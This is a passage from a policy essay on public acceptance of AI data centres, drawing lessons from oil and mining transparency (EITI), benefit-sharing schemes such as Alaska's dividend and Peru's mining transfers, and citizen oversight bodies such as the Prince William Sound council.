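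Tobacco companies show how long a company can survive public dislike. Americans rate them far worse than AI companies, yet people still buy cigarettes. A company's sales depend on its customers, and most of the people who despise it may never have been customers.

Construction has continued despite public opposition. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports real delays and moratoriums alongside continued growth in construction starts. Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* (2026) cites Heatmap figures showing that opponents were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centres in January, and that about 40% of projects facing sustained opposition are eventually cancelled. Even if all 99 faced sustained opposition, that rate would mean about 40 cancellations, or 5% of all planned projects. In Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*, Professor Aldrich also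 says that developers who meet organised resistance relocate rather than stop building.

This case is strong and probably right as a description of 2026, but it is weaker as a forecast. Tobacco companies have kept their customers, but public dislike has affected them in other ways, since many governments tax their products heavily and restrict their advertising. They also don't need a new $16 billion building to keep up production, while frontier developers need much more computing power for their plans. The January figures predate most of the year's opposition, and relocation gets harder as more places refuse.

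Relocation may also move the burden to people less able to refuse it. Gutierrez found that only four of the 46 projects were in areas in the top fifth nationally for their share of people of colour, and only two were in the top fifth for low-income residents. An even spread would put about nine in each group. This could mean that poorer places lose their fights against data centres, or that companies propose fewer there. It is impossible to tell which from the list, because it contains only projects that opponents stopped or stalled.

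### Who loses when a town refuses

Public refusal has most affected access to land, permits and power. In Warrenton, Virginia, the council narrowly approved an Amazon data centre in 2023. All four members who had voted for it lost their seats the next year, the new council reversed the approval, and a court ruled the permit illegal. Voters can put the same pressure on power supply where they elect the regulator. Ruddock reports that Democrats won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission in November, after data centres' effect on electricity bills had become an issue in the previous year's elections. But in Saline, construction of a $16 billion data centre began weeks after residents voted against it.

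There is much less sign that public refusal has affected sales, training or investment. None of the tallies records a developer failing to train a model because a town refused a project. Investors did become more nervous in November 2026. *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) lists the local votes alongside a fall in technology shares and an expected valuation for Anthropic about $600 billion below earlier hopes. However, it also lists safety incidents, doubts about whether the industry's spending will pay off and scandals among its leaders, so it would be a mistake to attribute the fall to public refusal.

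AI developers often don't own the data centres that towns refuse. One firm may own the building, a second may rent it and fill it with computers, and an AI developer may then buy computing time from the second. The site's owner bears the loss first, and contracts determine how much of it reaches the others. SemiAnalysis describes delays at data centres that Core Scientific was building for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, but still expected CoreWeave to reach its target for the end of 2026 because other sites were on time. A developer that buys from several such suppliers has even more protection, although a general shortage would raise the price it pays.

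Google and Amazon are more exposed because they also build for themselves, but residents may not know whom they are dealing with. In Indianapolis, Google applied through a company called Deep Meadow Ventures, and Google's name stayed out of public view for nearly six months, until a resident's public records request prompted a local journalist to identify it. Opposition spread across party lines, and by the September meeting a crowd outside was chanting "Go away, Google!" Gutierrez found that secrecy, including hidden customers and non-disclosure agreements with officials, was the most consistent complaint in the cases studied closely.

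## Evaluations of openness in oil, gas and mining

Residents often object to secrecy, so a company that wants to regain acceptance might start by publishing more. Publishing usually costs less than sharing revenue, and companies find it easier than letting outsiders overrule them. Oil, gas and mining companies have more than twenty years' experience of it through the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), under which companies and governments disclose the payments between them.

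*Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative been a success?* (Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala, 2017) traces the initiative (EITI) to Angola, where secrecy about oil money led the campaign group Global Witness to call for an international transparency scheme in 1998. The EITI started in 2003. By early 2016, 51 countries were taking part, but Angola was not. According to *The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) and trust in politicians* (Fenton Villar, 2020), companies wanted to look responsible while working in corrupt countries, and governments later came to see the scheme as a way to win their citizens' trust. Most of the evidence is therefore about governments and is a less direct guide to whether people accept an oil company.

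### Matching two sets of books

Companies report what they paid the government, and government agencies report what they received. An independent administrator, usually an accounting firm, compares the figures and asks about any that differ. A national board of officials, companies and civil society groups oversees the work and should follow up on any unexplained gaps.

Suppose one oil company and its host government report the following for the same year.

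| Invented example, in millions of dollars | Company says it paid | Government says it received | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit tax | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| Royalty on oil produced | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| One-off fee for the licence | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 150 | 132 | 18 |

The administrator asks both sides for receipts. The company paid $8 million of its tax on 31 December and the tax office recorded it in January, so that gap is harmless. No agency has a record of the $10 million licence fee. The published report lists the fee as unexplained, and the board should try to find out where it went.

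Reporting each company separately helps because discrepancies can cancel out in national totals. If the government recorded $10 million more from a second company than that company said it had paid, the totals would no longer show the missing licence fee. The EITI now requires figures for each company, after critics complained in its early years that it did not ask for enough detail.

Even when a company's reported payments match the government's reported receipts, the company may have paid less than it owed. If it owed a royalty of $60 million and a bribed official accepted $40 million, both sides would report $40 million. The comparison also cannot show whether the government signed a bad contract or wasted the money. The EITI's 2016 rules also cover licences, production, the ultimate owners of companies and how governments spend the revenue. But in many countries companies can still choose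 whether to report, so some payments may be missing.

Reconciliation works because the payer and the recipient each keep a record. When an AI developer tests its own model, nobody else has a record to compare with its safety report.

In Nigeria, the process uncovered nearly $10 billion in missing payments, including unpaid tax and money that nobody could trace. Fenton Villar reports that the government has begun to recover some of it.

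### What 45 evaluations found

Rustad and colleagues collected 45 evaluations of the EITI. Many covered more than one of its goals, so there were 140 findings in all. The table shows the findings on the goals most relevant here.

| Goal | Success | Mixed | Failure | Too early to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping governments report on time and clearly | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving civil society an effective role on national boards | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
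| Increasing public understanding, debate and influence | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Reducing corruption | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Increasing investment and aid | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Improving governance and living standards | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The EITI has been good at getting governments to publish figures and much worse at getting the public to use them. In Liberia, 41.5% of people surveyed in 2008 said they had heard of the national scheme. A 2014 survey of 500 people in Albania's oil and mining regions found very little awareness, even though the country had met the EITI's requirements the year before. Rustad and colleagues suggest that national revenue figures matter little to people whose concerns are local, and that repression stops some people from acting on what they learn.

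Investment is the exception among the broader goals. Membership suggests to investors that a country is a safer place to put money, and some international lenders require it before lending. Unlike most citizens, investors and lenders have money to withhold, and they can respond to a country's membership without reading any reports.

The tally is crude because it weights a comparison of many countries the same as a case study of one. Evaluations that the EITI commissioned reported success in 73% of their findings, compared with about half for independent evaluations. The evaluation funder 3ie rates its confidence in the review by Rustad and colleagues as "low". U4's *Has the EITI been successful?*, a shorter review of 50 evaluations, concludes that there is still too little evidence about how EITI membership would lead to development.

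### The problem of who joins

Countries choose whether to join the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), so a simple comparison of members with non-members can mislead because the two groups may have differed from the start. Rustad and colleagues cite research by David-Barrett and Okamura showing that highly corrupt, resource-rich countries are less interested in joining, while countries that depend on aid are among the keenest. A reforming government may also join while taking other measures against corruption. Two studies of Nigeria concluded that the EITI was added to reforms already under way, and that President Obasanjo used it to gain goodwill in the West.

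In *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) using the Bayesian Corruption Indicator*, Fenton Villar (2021) tried to address this problem by giving more weight to non-members that resembled members as they were before joining, so that the two groups matched on average. Fenton Villar then compared how much corruption scores changed in each group. For example, if members improved by five points and the reweighted non-members by two, the estimated effect would be three points. Contrary to many leading studies, the paper found that corruption scores had improved significantly among members, with the strongest evidence for countries that fully met the EITI's standards.

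This is a better test than comparing the same country before and after it joined, but the weighting can only balance measured characteristics. A new president's determination to fight corruption is hard to measure. Countries that complete the process are likely to have more determined governments, which could explain why they had the strongest results.

However, Sovacool and Andrews, whose work Rustad and colleagues review, found that Liberia and Azerbaijan had slightly better governance before they reached full compliance than afterwards. They attribute this to both governments having a reputation to protect while they were trying to qualify, and little fear of expulsion afterwards. If so, an AI developer might also behave best while outsiders are still deciding whether to approve of it.

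Governments often copy their neighbours, so a country surrounded by EITI members is more likely to join, whatever its own politicians are like. Fenton Villar used neighbours' membership to isolate the part of a country's participation that did not depend on how much people already trusted its government. The study found more trust in politicians in member countries, most consistently in those that fully met the standards.

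This method works only if neighbours' membership affects trust in no other way, which is doubtful because neighbouring countries often share wars, aid donors and dependence on the same commodities. The measure of trust is a bigger problem for studying public acceptance. It comes from a World Economic Forum survey that asks business executives to rate politicians' ethical standards. These executives have more in common with the investors whom the EITI seems to reassure than with villagers beside a mine.

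### An experiment with news of a gas discovery

Random assignment avoids the problem of self-selection. In *Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues (2020) used it to study an information campaign in 206 communities in Cabo Delgado, a poor province in northern Mozambique, after companies found an enormous gas field off the coast. The campaign's sponsors included the provincial government and the EITI's Mozambican branch.

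The researchers grouped communities into sets of four with similar characteristics, then let chance decide what each would receive. Rural communities within 3 km of each other got the same treatment, to stop the news from spreading between groups, so the final numbers were slightly uneven:

- **No campaign:** 55 communities.
- **Leader only:** in 50 communities, facilitators told only the village or neighbourhood chief.
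- **Leader and citizens:** in 51 communities, they told everybody.
- **Leader and citizens, with deliberation:** in 50 communities, they told everybody, and committees of about ten citizens also discussed how to spend the future gas revenue. The district administrator received their conclusions.

The campaign ran in March and April 2017. It covered the size of the discovery and people's rights to information, local investment, compensation and priority for jobs. Many residents could not read well, so facilitators explained this in local languages, and actors performed a play about a family discussing the gas. *Using information to break the political resource curse in natural gas management* (Armand, Costa and colleagues, 2019) describes the accompanying leaflet as mostly pictures. In the communities where the campaign reached citizens, 91% of the sampled households had someone attend a meeting.

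The researchers also tested leaders' honesty by giving each 400 meticais (roughly $7) to buy food for community meetings and checking how much they spent. The table combines the two groups in which citizens received the information. "No clear change" means the difference from communities with no campaign was not statistically significant.

| Outcome | No campaign | Leader only | Leader and citizens |
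|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens who knew of the gas discovery | 67% | No clear change | Up 25 points |
| Share of the food money the leader kept | 23% | Up 14 points | No clear change |
| Citizens expecting their household to benefit, among those who knew | 69% | No clear change | Up 7 points |
| Citizens who reported involvement in violence | 19% | No clear change | Down 5 points |
| Communities with a violent event within 5 km in the next year | 13% | No clear change | Down 9 points |

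Where only leaders received the news, they apparently did not pass it on, since citizens there knew no more than before. These leaders also kept more of the food money. Armand and colleagues think they may have done so to strengthen their hold on power before the gas revenue arrived, or because being singled out by the campaign made them feel more important. However, these leaders were no more likely to let individuals take zinc roofing sheets meant for the community, so the evidence that they became greedier is mixed.

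Armed extremists began attacking civilians in the province in October 2017, six months after the campaign. Armand and colleagues suggest that people who expected to benefit from the gas had more to lose by fighting. The fall in violence is the most striking result, but it is based on few cases, since 13% of 55 communities is only seven. The experiment is good evidence that telling everybody reduced violence compared with doing nothing, but weak evidence that it did so more than telling the leader alone, because that difference was not statistically significant.

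The effects on trust were smaller. Telling citizens slightly raised their trust in leaders they knew personally, which was already 2.9 out of 3. Average trust across all the survey questions did not clearly rise, and there were weak signs that it fell where only the leader had the information. Citizens also played a game in which they could send money to their leader, who received three times the amount and chose how much to return. The campaign did not measurably change how much citizens sent.

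The committees seem to have added little. When Armand and colleagues compared communities with and without them, only two of 11 groups of outcomes differed at the 10% significance level, and chance alone would produce about one. Citizens with committees took more part in community activities but demanded slightly less accountability from leaders. The final analysis shows no advantage in trust for communities with committees, although Fenton Villar summarises an earlier version of the results in which trust rose only where the committees had met.

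In Tanzania, by contrast, discussion clearly changed voters' views. In *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2022) invited a nationally representative sample of voters to discuss gas policy with experts and in small groups. Participants became more supportive of independent oversight of gas revenue and limits on government borrowing, and information by itself did not explain the change. They also became even keener to spend the money quickly. The two experiments are compatible, because discussion could change people's views on policy without making them trust anyone more.

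### What people need besides the figures

Armand, Costa and colleagues explain that the Mozambican campaign was based on the theory that people who understood how the gas industry was run, and had a way to discuss it publicly, would make demands on the institutions responsible. The results support the part about understanding. But even in the communities without committees, somebody came and explained the news, so the experiment does not show that putting the same facts on a website would have had any effect.

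There is less evidence about what happens when people can act on what they learn. Rustad and colleagues cite a study by Etter that found a significant fall in corruption after Peru joined the EITI but not after Mali did. Etter thought the difference arose partly because Peru already had a functioning civil society and partly because its government was more serious about the scheme. A comparison of only two countries cannot show which mattered more.

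Disclosure can also make people more suspicious. Armand and colleagues mention an experiment in Tanzania by Cappelen and colleagues in which videos about a gas discovery made people expect more corruption. A video can warn people that officials may steal from them without giving them any way to prevent it. The campaign in Mozambique told people about their legal rights, and they became more optimistic. A grievance may lower trust when people have no remedy for it, but these results can't establish that because the campaigns differed in content and took place in different countries. A proper test would give everyone the same bad news and offer only some of them a remedy.

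Nigeria comes closest to a real case of bad news being disclosed along with a remedy. Clare Short, who chaired the EITI's board, argued that revealing the missing billions increased trust because people could see which loopholes the government needed to close. People surveyed in the capital, Abuja, thought the process had improved the management of oil money. But Short had an interest in the scheme's success, and views in the capital may not represent those in the oil-producing regions.

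The campaign in Mozambique also gave people unusually good news, telling them that the gas could bring in $500 billion in tax by 2045. But the government had not yet decided how to channel any of it to local authorities. Trust based on that expectation could easily turn into resentment if the money never reached the villages.

A company that publishes a report chooses its subject and can leave out anything embarrassing, but when it answers questions, other people choose the subject and can ask again if the reply is evasive. Answering questions is closer to the fair hearing in Tyler's theory, and to the residents' committee that made readers of the Australian mine letter more accepting. Fenton Villar describes an experiment in western Uganda by Coleman and colleagues, in which residents learned about oil companies' plans at forums that also helped them decide what to raise with the companies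 and the government. Residents of communities with forums became significantly more confident that decision-makers shared important information with the public.

The EITI publishes its reports for everyone, but only members of its national boards have a regular chance to question companies and officials. A 2011 evaluation found that the boards had become legitimate places for dialogue in Nigeria, Gabon and Mongolia. Other studies found that civil society's role on the boards was severely restricted in Azerbaijan, Kyrgyzstan and Ghana. Governments can sometimes choose a board's members, and may pick people who will not ask difficult questions. Even where a board works well, a farmer with a question about a local mine has to find a member willing to ask it.

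## Case studies of benefit sharing in oil and mining

Benefit sharing gives some of the money from oil and mining to the people who live beside a mine or to everyone in a state, whereas publishing what a company pays does not change who gets the money. The mining surveys linked a fair division of gains with acceptance, but the letters in the Australian experiment offered residents only a forecast of jobs. Real schemes have paid out billions of dollars, and their results depend heavily on who controls the money.

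| Way of sharing | Example | Who decides | Who gets the money | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash dividend | Alaska | State legislature, every year | Every eligible resident | Strong attachment to the dividend, but no good measure of trust in oil companies |
| Transfers to local government | Peru | National law sets the shares, local politicians choose the projects | Governments in mining regions | More protest where large sums reached weak local governments |
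| Terms for a host town | Waihi, New Zealand | The company and an independent hearings panel | Some property owners, plus community projects | Mining continued, with complaints from people left out |
| Company-run projects | Four mines in Bolivia | The company, after bargaining with local groups | Mostly the groups it bargains with | Public goods at two mines, deeper local divisions at two |

### A dividend for every Alaskan

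Companies that extract oil from Alaska's state land pay the state a royalty. The state constitution requires at least 25% of mineral royalties to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, and a later law raises this to 50% for leases issued after 1979. *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, by the state corporation that manages the fund (APFC), explains that the state may invest the deposits but never spend them, and that profits from the investments go into a reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority. A law limits each year's withdrawal to 5% of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six financial years. For the 2027 financial year that average was $79.9 billion, so the limit was $4.0 billion.

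The legislature then decides how much of the withdrawal goes to public services and how much to dividends. In 2026 it set the dividend at $1,000 and added a $200 energy payment for each of nearly 600,000 people, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The $1,000 dividends therefore cost about $600 million in total, or 15% of the $4.0 billion.

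Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend used to depend on a formula tied to the fund's investment performance (Fortune, 2025). In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget crisis, Governor Bill Walker cut an expected payment of about $2,052 to $1,022. The state's supreme court later held that the constitution does not guarantee a dividend and that the legislature has to approve one each year (McCabe, *How does the PFD belong to you?*). The amount residents receive now depends on what politicians agree on.

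Alaskans are attached to the dividend. *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters* (Harstad, 2017) describes a telephone survey of 1,004 voters for the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments. According to Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, 81% said the dividend improved their quality of life. Asked to choose, 64% preferred paying a state income tax to losing the dividend, compared with 29% in 1984. The sponsor wanted results that favoured cash payments, but it is hard to attribute such a large shift to its influence.

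None of this shows that Alaskans trust oil companies. The closest evidence is a poll of 506 people in November 1998, in which 95% thought oil and gas development had been good or very good for the state. Hall (1999), in *Nine out of ten Alaskans*, reports that the pollster presented the results to an association of firms that supply the industry. The poll is old, and respondents could have given that answer because of the jobs and low taxes while thinking the companies dishonest. We also can't observe what Alaskans would think if the state had produced oil but never paid a dividend.

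The design of the fund gives residents little reason to feel grateful to the companies. Take $100 of royalties from an old lease. The fund receives $25 of it, and if the investment keeps its value, the state can withdraw $1.25 a year. At the 2026 split, about 19 cents of that reaches residents as dividends. The cheque comes from the state, and the money comes from shares, bonds and property, so someone who turns against an oil company loses nothing by it. (The proposed public fund of AI company shares would tie people more closely to the companies, since its value would fall with theirs.)

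Alaskans who want to protect the state's dividend may even want oil companies to pay more tax. When the state was running out of savings, AARP, which represents older Americans, asked its Alaskan members about five ways to fix the budget, including capping the dividend and raising oil and gas taxes.

The Alaska Permanent Fund dividend was meant to give residents a reason to care about the fund. *The Opportunity Costs of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Marks, 2017) describes it as a way to create a constituency for managing the fund well. It has worked, at least in that politicians who change the payment have to answer for it. An oil company making similar payments to win goodwill would have gained much less from them.

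### Why more mining money brought more conflict in Peru

Peru sends its mining money to local and regional governments. Under a system called the *canon minero*, half of the income tax paid by mining companies returns to the regions where they mine. If a mine pays $100 million in income tax, the $50 million is divided as follows:

- $5 million for the district that contains the mine
- $12.5 million for municipalities in the same province
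- $20 million for municipalities across the wider region
- $12.5 million for the regional government, which passes some to public universities

Politicians from mining regions lobbied for these rules, and mining companies backed them, partly hoping to calm unrest. Mineral prices then rose, and within three years the transfers had grown twelvefold. In 2007, six of Peru's 25 regions, with only 16% of the population, received more than 67% of the money, over ten times as much per person as the other regions. One of the six was Cajamarca, where protests later halted the Conga mine.

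Arellano-Yanguas (2011), in *Aggravating the Resource Curse*, concluded that sending the money to mining areas and encouraging companies to take a bigger local role had made conflict worse. In an early version of the analysis, from 2008, he measured conflict using the national ombudsman's monthly reports of social conflicts, giving each active conflict three points and each dormant one a single point. He then divided each region's total by its population and looked for what best explained the differences between regions.

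Poverty and mining transfers together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. New mining concessions and other government transfers made no clear difference. Mining transfers did not matter in 2005, when poverty did, but by 2007 they were the most important factor. That timing fits the explanation, although the data cover only 25 regions over three years.

Fieldwork in the mining regions suggested two reasons. The first is that communities used conflict to bargain. Many communities near working mines wanted jobs, contracts, compensation for land they had sold too cheaply, or the fulfilment of old promises, rather than closure of the mine. Some demanded a share of "wealth that they think belongs to them", which closely matches the idea of perceived expropriation. They thought the government sided with the company, and the company had little reason to negotiate at length unless it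 needed their land or water. So communities protested as though they wanted to stop the mine, and then negotiated over money.

The second reason is that people fought over the transfers themselves. Residents turned against mayors who could not spend the money well. Municipalities disputed the regional governments' allocations, and neighbouring districts quarrelled over boundaries where the land might hold minerals or water. In parts of Ancash and Moquegua, unskilled labourers on municipal projects came to earn more than teachers and police officers, who then protested. Arellano-Yanguas's thesis, *Local politics, conflict and development in Peruvian mining regions* (2011), also reports that governments receiving large transfers improved their economic and welfare indicators no more than the rest of the country.

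The transfers explain only part of the extra conflict. They are a fixed share of companies' taxes, so they rise with profits, and high profits also give villages more to bargain for. Some of the conflict would have happened even if the central government in Lima had kept all the money. The result is also less stable than its fame suggests. Orihuela, Pérez and Huaroto (2019), in *Do Fiscal Windfalls Increase Mining Conflicts?*, repeated the analysis over a longer period and found that the result depended on the years covered and on how they defined the variables.

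Murillo and Sardon (2024), in *Commodity Booms, Local State Capacity, and Development*, compared districts in Peru, which has more than 1,800 of them. They separated the districts that received large transfers during the 2004–2011 boom, roughly $130 or more per person, from the rest. They then divided the districts again by how much local tax each had collected per person before the boom, a rough measure of the district government's ability to get things done.

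Protests rose by about half in districts where weak governments received large transfers, but not where strong governments received similar sums. Households also gained income in the districts with strong governments, which built more roads and connected more homes to sewers. To check that these results did not arise from companies choosing promising places to mine, Murillo and Sardon used the copper and gold in each district's ground to predict its transfers, and got similar results.

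Districts were not randomly assigned good government, and those that collect more tax may also be richer or have residents who trust officials more. Murillo and Sardon found that strong and weak districts had similar income growth where transfers were small, which reduces this concern for the income results but does not resolve it for protests. Their explanation is still easy to believe, because people knew the money had come and could see that there was no road.

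The transfers can do good under other conditions. Bancalari and Rud (2024), in *Resource Windfalls, Public Expenditures and Local Economies*, found that they raised employment and earnings in municipalities without extraction of their own. But the system is not well liked in Peru. According to Chatham House's *State capacity, mining and community relations in Peru* (2024), those involved broadly agree that it is too complicated, leaves out regions that mining affects indirectly, and makes nobody properly accountable for the spending. A cash dividend would avoid the problem of weak municipal governments, because handing out equal payments does not require engineers, but it would not build roads either.

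### Panguna and the people who got the damage

The Panguna copper and gold mine on Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea, opened in 1972. Rio Tinto controlled the company that ran it, Bougainville Copper. The usual figures, which originate in the company's accounts, put the national government's share of the proceeds at about 60%, outside shareholders' at about a third, the provincial government's at about 4% and local landowners' at about 1%.

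The damage was divided differently. The mine left about a billion tonnes of waste, much of it in the river system that people downstream relied on. Some landowners demanded far more compensation, and in late 1988 militants began sabotaging the mine, which closed in 1989. According to Rio Tinto, an uprising and civil war followed and lasted until 1998. Estimates of the death toll run as high as 20,000.

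The 1% share was certainly poor, but a larger one, say 5%, might not have prevented the war. Bougainville had an independence movement that was older than the dispute over compensation, and many people there saw the national government's 60% as money leaving the island for a state they had not wanted to join. More money would not have cleaned the river either. Panguna is good evidence that a project can make a country a great deal of money and still be intolerable to the people beside it, but we cannot tell from it what share would have been enough.

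The damage from the Panguna mine has outlasted its revenue by decades. *Panguna human rights report fuels Bougainville demands for Rio Tinto-funded mine clean-up* (Armbruster, 2024) reports that landowners took their grievances to the Australian government in 2020. Rio Tinto agreed the next year to fund an independent study. The engineering firm Tetra Tech Coffey spent two years on it and published the results in December 2024. More than 25,000 people live around and downstream of the mine, according to RNZ (2024), and the study confirmed that some of the dangers there are life-threatening. They include toxic chemicals, flooding, and old structures and levees that could collapse. The study made more than 30 recommendations, according to National Indigenous Times' *Rio Tinto urged to accelerate action on remediation of Panguna mine disaster*.

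Rio Tinto accepted the findings. It formed a group with Bougainville's government and Bougainville Copper to work out a remedy, and described an agreement to carry out works at four especially dangerous sites. But when the group was announced, the company had never committed to paying for a full clean-up, and a year after the study residents were still pressing it for funds. In April 2026, Rio Tinto (2026) responded to complaints of delay by pointing to its continuing talks.

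RNZ's *Rio Tinto announces MOU to address Panguna mine legacy issues* explains that Rio Tinto has given its shares in Bougainville Copper, the company that dug the pit, to the governments of Papua New Guinea and Bougainville. Residents who seek payment from the company are now partly seeking it from their own governments. A clean-up fund, paid into while the mine was still earning, would have spared them from having to do so.

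### Mining under the town of Waihi

The gold mine at Waihi, on New Zealand's North Island, extends beneath people's houses. Newmont, the company that gave up on Conga, used to own it, and OceanaGold now runs it. The mine is still operating, even though residents complain about much the same things as people near other mines.

Part of the reason is that someone other than the company set the terms. When the company applied to dig the Correnso mine under the east of the town, an Independent Commissioners' Hearings Panel heard the arguments, granted consent for that mine alone, and added conditions beyond those any party had proposed. The panel thought the benefits were significant and most of the harms minor, except for vibration and its effects on property values and on how people felt about living there.

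The company paid compensation to owners within the area to be mined and funded projects for the wider town, including a $400,000 programme that insulated nearly 300 houses. But compensation needs a boundary, and the Bay of Plenty Times reported that owners just outside it were the worst off, because their houses lost value and they got nothing. A company spokesman said prices did drop after big projects but recovered. A campaigner on the other side of town said she could no longer see a future there.

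WSP's *Social Impact Assessment* (2022) records that the complaint persisted in consultations on a later expansion, where some people wanted the company to compensate every owner in Waihi. Others mentioned jobs and prosperity. The mine's owners have also paid for regular polling, and Phoenix Research summarises seven surveys of the community between 1992 and 2017. Consent conditions require OceanaGold to keep a plan for the mine's social effects, and WSP's *Social Impact Management Plan Framework 2026* (2026) covers jobs, housing, community life and health.

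Waihi's residents seem to tolerate the mine more than they like it. On Thomson and Boutilier's ladder, that would be acceptance, perhaps with some approval. The comparison with Panguna has limits, since Waihi's residents own their homes under a settled legal system and nobody there was fighting for independence. But they did have a hearing before the digging started, a panel that could refuse permission, and terms that the company had to keep afterwards. Landowners at Panguna did not get an independent account of the damage until 2024.

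### Paying whoever can stop the mine

Companies often prefer to run projects themselves, because they can choose the clinic, open it and put their name on it. Matthew Amengual's *Buying stability* (2017), presented earlier as *The Local Politics of Mining in Bolivia*, examines this practice at four privately owned mines in Bolivia. The companies' efforts to reduce the risk that local people posed to the mine shaped who benefited.

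At two of the mines, the company tried to turn the community's own organisations into stable negotiating partners, and then spent money on public goods and diversifying the local economy. At the other two, it negotiated in ways that deepened existing splits and set local groups against one another. The same motive produced quite different results because a company that needs one lasting agreement with an organised community has to offer something most people want. If the community is divided, it can be cheaper to satisfy whichever faction is currently causing trouble.

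The costs of conflict give companies an incentive to pay communities to end blockades. A week of delay costs a very large mine about $20 million, so it would save money by paying a village $1 million to lift a blockade half a day sooner. The next village, perhaps with a stronger complaint such as a polluted well, will hear about the payment and learn that a blockade gets results faster than a letter. Arellano-Yanguas found something similar in Peru, where communities believed that only conflict would make a company negotiate with them as equals.

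Payments made to end a road blockade settle one dispute but help start others. They also miss people who have no road to block, such as families far downstream. This does not make protest illegitimate, because in many of these places nothing else had ever worked. A company could weaken the incentive to block roads by fixing its payments in advance and answering complaints on the same terms whether or not there is a blockade. It would have to do this while the road was open, when its managers feel the least pressure to spend money.

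### When a payment is a bribe

Critics of benefit sharing say that it bribes people to put up with harm. The Peruvian transfers are a fair example, since mining companies supported them partly to quiet unrest, and so is any clinic that a company offers just before a vote on its permit. However, few Alaskans would describe their dividend as a bribe.

Alaskans don't see the oil dividend as a favour they must return, mainly because they think the money was already theirs. KTOO's *How Alaska decided to give its oil wealth to everyone* (2017) describes Governor Jay Hammond's idea of "Alaska, Inc.", with every resident as a shareholder. Hammond feared that politicians would otherwise spend the oil money on pet projects and well-connected friends. Clem Tillion, an ally in the legislature, called the cheque "your share as an owner of the resource".

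The payment also does not depend on support for drilling. An Alaskan who campaigns against drilling gets the same $1,000 as one who works on a rig. The most practical test of whether a payment is a bribe may be whether it stops if the recipient says no. By that test, a school that a company will build only if the town approves its mine is a bribe, however useful the school would be. Equal shares under a public rule help too, because nobody has to wonder what a neighbour did to get more.

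Compensation for damage depends on harm, not ownership. A Waihi homeowner whose walls shake because of the mine has a claim even if she owns none of the gold. The payment looks like something she is owed if it matches the harm and the company still has to limit the vibration. It starts to look like a bribe if it replaces that duty, or if she must give up her right to complain in order to receive it.

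A mining company can meet some of these conditions by itself. It can publish its rules, pay people who oppose it and keep compensation separate from consent. But making residents the owners of what it digs up takes a law or a constitution. In Alaska, the state owned the resources before it set up a fund.

Reducing a payment is politically harder once it has been treated as people's due. Governor Walker's 2016 cut to Alaska's dividend saved the state about $1,030 per person during a budget crisis, but Alaskans who regarded the full dividend as their own property felt that he had taken their money.

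## Case studies of independent oversight in oil and mining

People who distrust a mining company will not take its word that their river is safe to drink from, and paying them a dividend does not show whether it is. Some companies have therefore let outsiders check, usually after an accident or scandal left them little choice. The overseers' independence depends on who appoints and pays them, what they are allowed to see, and whether they can stop any of the company's activities.

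| Case | Who chooses the overseers | Who pays | What they may see | Can they stop work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prince William Sound, Alaska, since 1990 | Local towns and interest groups | The terminal company, under contract | The terminal and its spill plans | No | Still active |
| Ekati, Canada, since 1997 | Mostly Indigenous governments and organisations | The mine's owner | Monitoring reports and plans | No | Still active |
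| Yanacocha, Peru, 2001–2006 | Any local group could join, as did the mine | Largely the mine, through an ombudsman | Some company data, but no sampling on mine property | No | Closed |
| Tailings standard, since 2020 | The mining company | The mining company | The dam's design and records | No | Too early to judge |
| Juukan Gorge, Australia, since 2025 | The traditional owners' own corporation | No budget announced | Mine plans, from an early stage | Perhaps | Too early to judge |

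The Alaskan and Canadian bodies have lasted for decades without any power to stop work, so a veto cannot be what kept them going.

### The council that Alyeska first refused

On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. It had loaded at the Valdez terminal. Alyeska, a company owned by oil producers, runs the terminal and the pipeline that supplies it. Before the spill, Alyeska had rejected a proposal for a citizens' group to advise it on the environment. It accepted one after the spill, once its owners had changed its management, according to a letter by Steiner (1994) about creating similar councils across the country.

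That group became a permanent body, the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council, which signed a contract with Alyeska on 8 February 1990. According to the council's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska*, the contract guarantees yearly funding, access to Alyeska's facilities and "absolute independence" from the company. Towns in the region and groups representing fishing, Alaska Natives, tourism and conservation choose the council's directors.

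The council's funding began at $2 million a year and now exceeds $4 million. US consumer prices have also more than doubled since 1990, so the budget has probably not grown in real terms. The council and Alyeska renegotiate the amount every three years, which gives Alyeska some leverage. But Alyeska cannot stop paying, because the contract lasts for as long as oil flows through the pipeline.

The Oil Pollution Act of August 1990 mandated citizens' councils for Prince William Sound and Cook Inlet in Alaska. Congress had identified complacency among oil companies and regulators as a root cause of the Exxon Valdez spill and wanted the councils to counter it, according to the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council's *About the Council*. The act also required new tankers to have double hulls, set dates for retiring single-hulled ones, and required large single-hulled tankers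 in the Sound to travel with two escort vessels. The councils can only advise. They cannot sue anyone except to enforce a contract, according to a summary of the law in PolicyRisk's *Terminal and tanker oversight and monitoring* (2026).

Advice can still matter if the company has to consider it seriously. The citizens' group told the Alaska State Legislature that its contract would set up a "formal and verifiable process" to ensure that Alyeska seriously considered its recommendations. By the group's own account, Alyeska had already used its comments in major revisions to the spill prevention and response plan.

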